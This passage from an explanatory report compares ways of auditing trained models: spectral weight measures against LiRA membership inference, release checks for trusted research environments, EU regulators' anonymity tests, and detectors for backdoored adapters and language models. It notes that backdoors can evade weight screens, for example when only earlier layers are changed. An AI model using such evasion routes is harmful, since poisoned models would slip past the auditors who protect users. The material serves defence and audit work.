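| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-Norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Log spectral norm | −0.55 | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
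| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Stable rank, which requires no data, predicted LiRA's AUC better than the generalization gap did on both datasets. But it did not predict the true positive rate on CIFAR10, and on Volkert a higher stable rank went with a lower true positive rate. Lower values of α and Log α-Norm went with a higher true positive rate on both datasets, though these correlations were weaker. For α above 2, Martin and Mahoney's theory would suggest the opposite, because a lower α should mean better generalization.

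Preen and Smith remark that stable rank seems to act mainly as a stand-in for model size. Stable rank grows with layer width even before a network has learned anything. An *n* by *n* matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about *n*/4, which is about 128 for a layer 512 units wide and 1,024 for one 4,096 units wide. Larger networks can also store more about individual records, so size alone could produce the correlation. Because an auditor can read a model's size directly from the file, the study would have to compare networks of the same size or include size as a competing predictor to show that stable rank adds something.

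Combining measures helped predict AUC but helped much less with the true positive rate. The generalization gap and the logarithm of stable rank together explained 82% of the variation in AUC on CIFAR10 and 62% on Volkert. The gap and Log α-Norm together explained only 19% of the variation in the logarithm of the true positive rate on CIFAR10 and 16% on Volkert.

### Flagging high-risk models

Preen and Smith also tested the measures as warning flags. They called a network high-risk if LiRA caught more than 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is 15 times the rate from guessing. These are the AUCs for separating high-risk networks from the others:

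| Measure | CIFAR10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Log α-Norm | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| α | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Stable rank | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Generalization gap | 0.47 | 0.79 |

On Volkert, stable rank put the high-risk network below the safer one in 71% of pairs. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.71 there but only 0.33 on CIFAR10, so an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which direction to use.

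Log α-Norm and α worked in the same direction on both datasets, but Log α-Norm's AUC on Volkert fell to 0.61 when the researchers raised the threshold for high risk to 20 times the rate from guessing. α was steadier, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77 on both datasets at all three thresholds. AUCs in this range are high enough to help decide which models to attack first, but too low to judge a model safe without attacking it.

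The study did not test its fitted predictors on networks left out of the fit, or check whether a predictor fitted on one dataset worked on the other. The 44 networks came from only 11 architectures, all of them plain networks without dropout or normalization layers. None were transformers or convolutional networks, so the results may not apply to language models or modern image classifiers.

Calculating the measures requires only the weights, but choosing a threshold requires comparable models that someone has already attacked. A developer who has the training data could also use the ratio of test loss to training loss, which takes little compute. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that this ratio is strongly related to LiRA's success. Preen and Smith did not include this ratio, so it is unclear whether spectral measures would add anything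 to it.

### Membership without recitation, and the reverse

It can be possible to tell that a model trained on a passage even if the passage is very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for their 140-million-parameter model, and 713 were members. They then entered the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50. For the most easily extracted member, this was about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for memorization. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of obtaining that text.

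The reverse can happen when a passage has many copies, for the same reason that near-duplicates have low self-influence. A model may be able to recite the Gettysburg Address, but shadow models trained without one web page containing it would still learn the speech from other pages. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so LiRA would not reveal whether the model trained on that page.

*Beyond Compression* provides a less controlled example. The researchers saw verbatim recitation in some outputs during their memorization tests, although the AUC for membership never exceeded 0.65. They did not check whether the membership attacks missed the recited problems.

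## Using these methods before a model is released

People who have to approve a model rarely have everything that these methods need. A secure research environment has the training data, while someone who downloads an adapter usually has only the adapter and its base model. The developer of a large language model has the weights and the data but can't afford to train many similar models for comparison. This table compares the methods, including some that test a model's outputs instead of inspecting its weights:

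| Method | Needs | Question it addresses | Cost | Strongest evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and generalization bounds | Weights, and data for most bounds | Is the average error low? | Low to moderate | Combined with margins, separated training on true labels from training on random ones | Bounds are too loose and ignore single records |
| α and correlation traps | Weights | Does a layer look overfitted? | Low | Traps appeared as test performance fell in three small tasks | Missed memorization before grokking |
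| Loss curvature | Weights, data and known memorized text | Which parts of the weights support recitation? | Moderate | Editing cut recited quotations from 99.9% to 16.1% | No measured detection rate |
| Data reconstruction | Weights; for text, also a base model and public documents | What was in the training data? | High | Recognizable images from networks trained on 500 images | Different data can fit the same weights |
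| Shortcut search | Weights, data and candidate cues | Which cue might a classifier rely on? | Low to moderate | Adding firemen cut accuracy on peafowl from 100% to 5.3% | Misses unlisted cues |
| Backdoor detectors trained on other models | Weights and labelled clean and backdoored models | Does the model resemble known backdoored ones? | High to set up, then low | AUC of 0.99 on one set of image classifiers | AUC of 0.52 when models and triggers changed |
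| Adapter statistics | Adapter and labelled adapters for the same base model | Is the adapter poisoned? | High to set up, then low | No errors on 100 test adapters for each of three base models | The useful statistic varies between base models |
| Directions of weight change | Weights, base model and ordinary text | What did fine-tuning change? | Moderate | Flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations for eight of nine kinds of backdoor | An incomplete record of the fine-tuning data |
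| Influence functions | Weights and candidate training records | Which records affected an output? | High | Found the source text of famous passages | Near-duplicates hide one another |
| Membership inference | Outputs, similar data and usually reference models | Did the model train on this record? | High | LiRA caught 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate | Misses most members |
| Trigger inversion | Weights, data and many runs | Which input activates a backdoor? | High | AUC of 0.93 where linear weight classification scored 0.52 | Slow, and weaker on complex triggers |
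| Recitation tests | Outputs and suspected text | Can the model reproduce this passage? | Moderate | A near-exact copy of a novel | Finds only what the tester tries |

### A model trained on confidential records

A researcher who trains a model in a trusted research environment needs staff approval to take it out. Staff can check a table of statistics for cells that describe too few people, but they can't check a neural network by reading it. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warns that a model isn't safe just because a checker sees nothing disclosive in it.

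The staff have the weights and the training data, and can ask the researcher for the training settings. They can therefore train comparable models and use almost any method in the table. The main limit is computation, since LiRA alone usually requires training dozens of extra models for each model tested.

Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, describe SACRO-ML, an open-source toolkit for these checks. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings, such as allowing a decision tree to create a category for a single person. The environment sets the limits in a file that researchers can't change. After training, the toolkit simulates three attacks:

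- LiRA.
- A worst-case membership attack, which learns from the model's outputs on the actual training and test records. A real attacker would rarely have this information.
- An attribute attack, which removes one value from a record, such as a diagnosis, and looks for the value that makes the model most confident.

The attribute attack should work equally well on training and test records if the model has learned only general patterns. If the attack correctly completes 12% of training records and 8% of test records, the ratio is 1.5. SACRO-ML treats any ratio above 1 as a leak.

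SACRO-ML can run its attacks on saved predictions, without the weights. Some environments also use the weights. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes the procedure at one UK environment, where staff have full access to the parameters, run several attacks and base their decision on the worst case. They also review the model's file size, its accuracy and a form describing the project.

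### Cheap checks before expensive attacks

Preen and Smith (2025) tested whether checks that take less computation could reduce the number of LiRA attacks that need to be run, in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*. Tree-based models sort records into groups through a series of questions, so their structure is easier to check than a neural network's.

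One check uses only the training settings. Preen and Smith derived simple rules from a dataset of 1,776 intensive-care patients to predict which settings would be among the riskiest fifth. On five other datasets, the rules identified 78% to 98% of the riskiest settings, and 68% to 92% of the settings they flagged were in that group. Avoiding the flagged settings usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, avoiding them lowered the best model's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

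The other check looks for structural warnings in the trained model, such as having too many parameters for the number of records, giving an output shared by very few people, or ruling out a class almost completely. Nearly all the flagged models showed some vulnerability to LiRA, but so did many unflagged ones. Preen and Smith conclude that a flag can justify refusing release without running an attack, but having no flags can't justify approval.

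The evidence for the structural check is weaker at low false positive rates. The LiRA attack did significantly better than guessing in only 451 of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings at one low rate, and in 97 at another. Among these cases, the difference between flagged and unflagged models disappeared. The check did better on a measure that compares the attack's most and least confident predictions.

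For neural networks, spectral measures such as α could play a similar role, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* describes them only as promising. Staff could also compare the losses on training and test data. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) estimates a model's overall risk from the difference between the highest losses in the two sets, without extra models.

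How much a successful attack reveals about a person depends on the dataset. Learning that someone took part in a general health survey reveals less than learning that they took part in a study of addiction treatment. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) recommends testing how much an attacker must already know about a patient for the attack to succeed. An attack that needs only a few facts is much more worrying than one that needs most of the medical record.

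### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024), the board of European data protection authorities, explains when a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. The chance that someone could extract a person's data from the model itself, or obtain it through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

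The requirement therefore covers attacks on the weights as well as on the outputs. Output filters may prevent a chatbot from revealing a patient's record, but they don't protect the record if the developer publishes the weights. The requirement also applies to every person, so a healthy α or a low membership AUC is not enough to meet it.

The EDPB adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It also allows the amount of testing to depend on who can use the model, so an internal model may need less testing than a public one.

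*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, sets out a procedure for checking whether a model has memorized training data. It lists warning signs such as rare or duplicated records, overfitting, and a large number of parameters relative to the training data. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, but a model with none of them may still have memorized data. CNIL says developers should start with the easiest attacks and repeat the analysis as new attacks appear.

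CNIL gives the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text used in the original training, but none from the reports. The hospital can then either assume that the reports are as easy to extract as the public text, or run stronger attacks to measure the risk for the reports separately.

Both regulators list reconstruction attacks among the possible tests, and some of these use only the weights. Neither lists spectral measures. Both also mention the number of parameters per training record, which doesn't depend on the values of the weights.

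The rules may come to depend more on context. In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). If regulators apply this to models, whether a file of weights counts as personal data could depend on who receives it and what other data they have.

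### An adapter from a public library

Someone who downloads an adapter can usually obtain the base model but not the fine-tuning data. They can calculate statistics of the adapter's weights, examine the directions in which it changes the base model, or search for a trigger. To use a trained detector, they also need clean and poisoned adapters for the same base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 adapters for each of their three model families. A library could create such a set once and use it to check every adapter.

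Their detector flagged none of the 50 benign test adapters in each family. If its false positive rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)⁵⁰. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 adapters in a library are poisoned. A false positive rate of 5.8% would produce about 580 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 10 poisoned adapters, fewer than 2% of the adapters it flagged would be poisoned. Combining the results for all three families lowers the upper limit on the average rate to about 2%, which still allows about 200 false alarms.

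A validation set would need about 300 benign adapters, with none flagged, to rule out more than 100 false alarms in this library. Ruling out more than ten would take about 3,000 with none flagged, or about 4,700 with one flagged.

The validation adapters must also resemble those in the library. The 50 benign test adapters all had the same rank and came from only four datasets, which the researchers had also used for calibration. Testing 3,000 more adapters of this kind would reveal little about adapters with other tasks, ranks or training settings.

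By the same calculation, catching all 50 poisoned adapters is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8%, and that limit applies only to the two triggers tested. A backdoor might also be harder to catch if the attacker changed only earlier layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured a separation between benign and poisoned adapters of 0.79 in layer 21 but only 0.07 in layer 9.

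### How staged screening could work

A library could use a cheap weight screen to decide which adapters deserve an expensive test:

1. It screens the weights of every adapter, with a threshold low enough to catch most planted backdoors.
2. It runs output tests or a trigger search on the flagged adapters.
3. It tests any suspected trigger on new inputs, and rejects the adapter if the trigger works reliably.

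Suppose the screen flags nine of the ten poisoned adapters and 580 benign ones. If a trigger search takes ten minutes, searching the flagged adapters takes about 98 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for the whole library. If the search then confirms 80% of the flagged poisoned adapters and wrongly confirms 2% of the flagged benign ones, the library would reject about seven poisoned adapters and 12 benign ones.

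About three poisoned adapters would remain. The trigger search would have missed two of them and never examined the third, because the weight screen had passed it. A second stage reduces false alarms but can't catch a backdoor that the first stage missed. The calculation also assumes that a benign adapter flagged by the weight screen is no more likely than any other benign adapter to be flagged by the trigger search. That may be wrong if a natural trojan causes both false alarms.

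Using several detectors in the first stage could reduce missed backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining one team's detectors, although the benefit varied on hidden test models. They also found no method guaranteed to remove a backdoor completely, so rejecting a poisoned adapter is safer than trying to repair it.

### What a clean result is worth

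A clean result from a weight screen is evidence of safety only if the screen would probably have flagged a poisoned model of that kind. The clean result multiplies the odds that an adapter is poisoned by:

miss rate / (1 − false positive rate)

In the example library, one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned. If the screen misses 10% of backdoors and has a false positive rate of 5.8%, a clean result lowers the chance that an adapter has a backdoor to about 1 in 9,400. If the screen misses every backdoor of a certain type, a clean result doesn't lower the chance that the adapter has a backdoor of that type. An auditor who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell which of these cases applies.

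Checking a random sample of the adapters that passed the screen would not solve this problem when backdoors are rare. If one poisoned adapter remained among about 9,400, a sample of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of including it. The library would instead have to plant backdoors in similar adapters and count how many the screen missed. This would still not give a reliable miss rate for backdoors designed to avoid the screen.

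### A large language model

The developer of a large language model has the weights, the training data and often saved versions from earlier in training. It can search for memorized text with recitation tests and use influence functions to trace suspicious outputs to training examples. But training dozens of full-sized models for LiRA or for a weight-based backdoor detector would be extremely expensive. An outside evaluator of an open-weight model would face the same expense and usually lacks the training data.

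Recitation is the most practical test for memorization, and Meta used it for Llama 3. The case of *1984* shows why developers should also report results for individual works and sensitive records, especially those that appear many times in the training data. CNIL notes that a few specific prompts can prove that a model has memorized something, but can't rule out memorization if they fail.

Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor detection method that may get around the shortage of comparable models. It trains several "student" models to imitate the model under test, then compares their weight norms with the original's. Large differences suggest a backdoor. The method was among the programme's most successful when few reference models were available, but training students for a very large model would also be expensive.

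Another experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activity. In 40 language models with planted backdoors, the best probe for each backdoor detected when that backdoor was triggered, with an average AUC of 0.935. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer. The probes needed examples containing the trigger, so a developer could use them to monitor a known backdoor but not to find an unknown one.

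Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection in large language models unsolved. The programme did not evaluate models with more than about seven billion parameters. For critical uses, they recommend testing by a dedicated red team (a group that tries to make the model fail) or a certification body. They also recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring the model after release.

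Neither these recommendations nor the guidance from HIC, CNIL and the EDPB requires a weights-only test before release. Such a requirement would be hard to justify for large language models at present because, without a measured miss rate for models of that size, developers would have no sound basis for choosing a pass mark.
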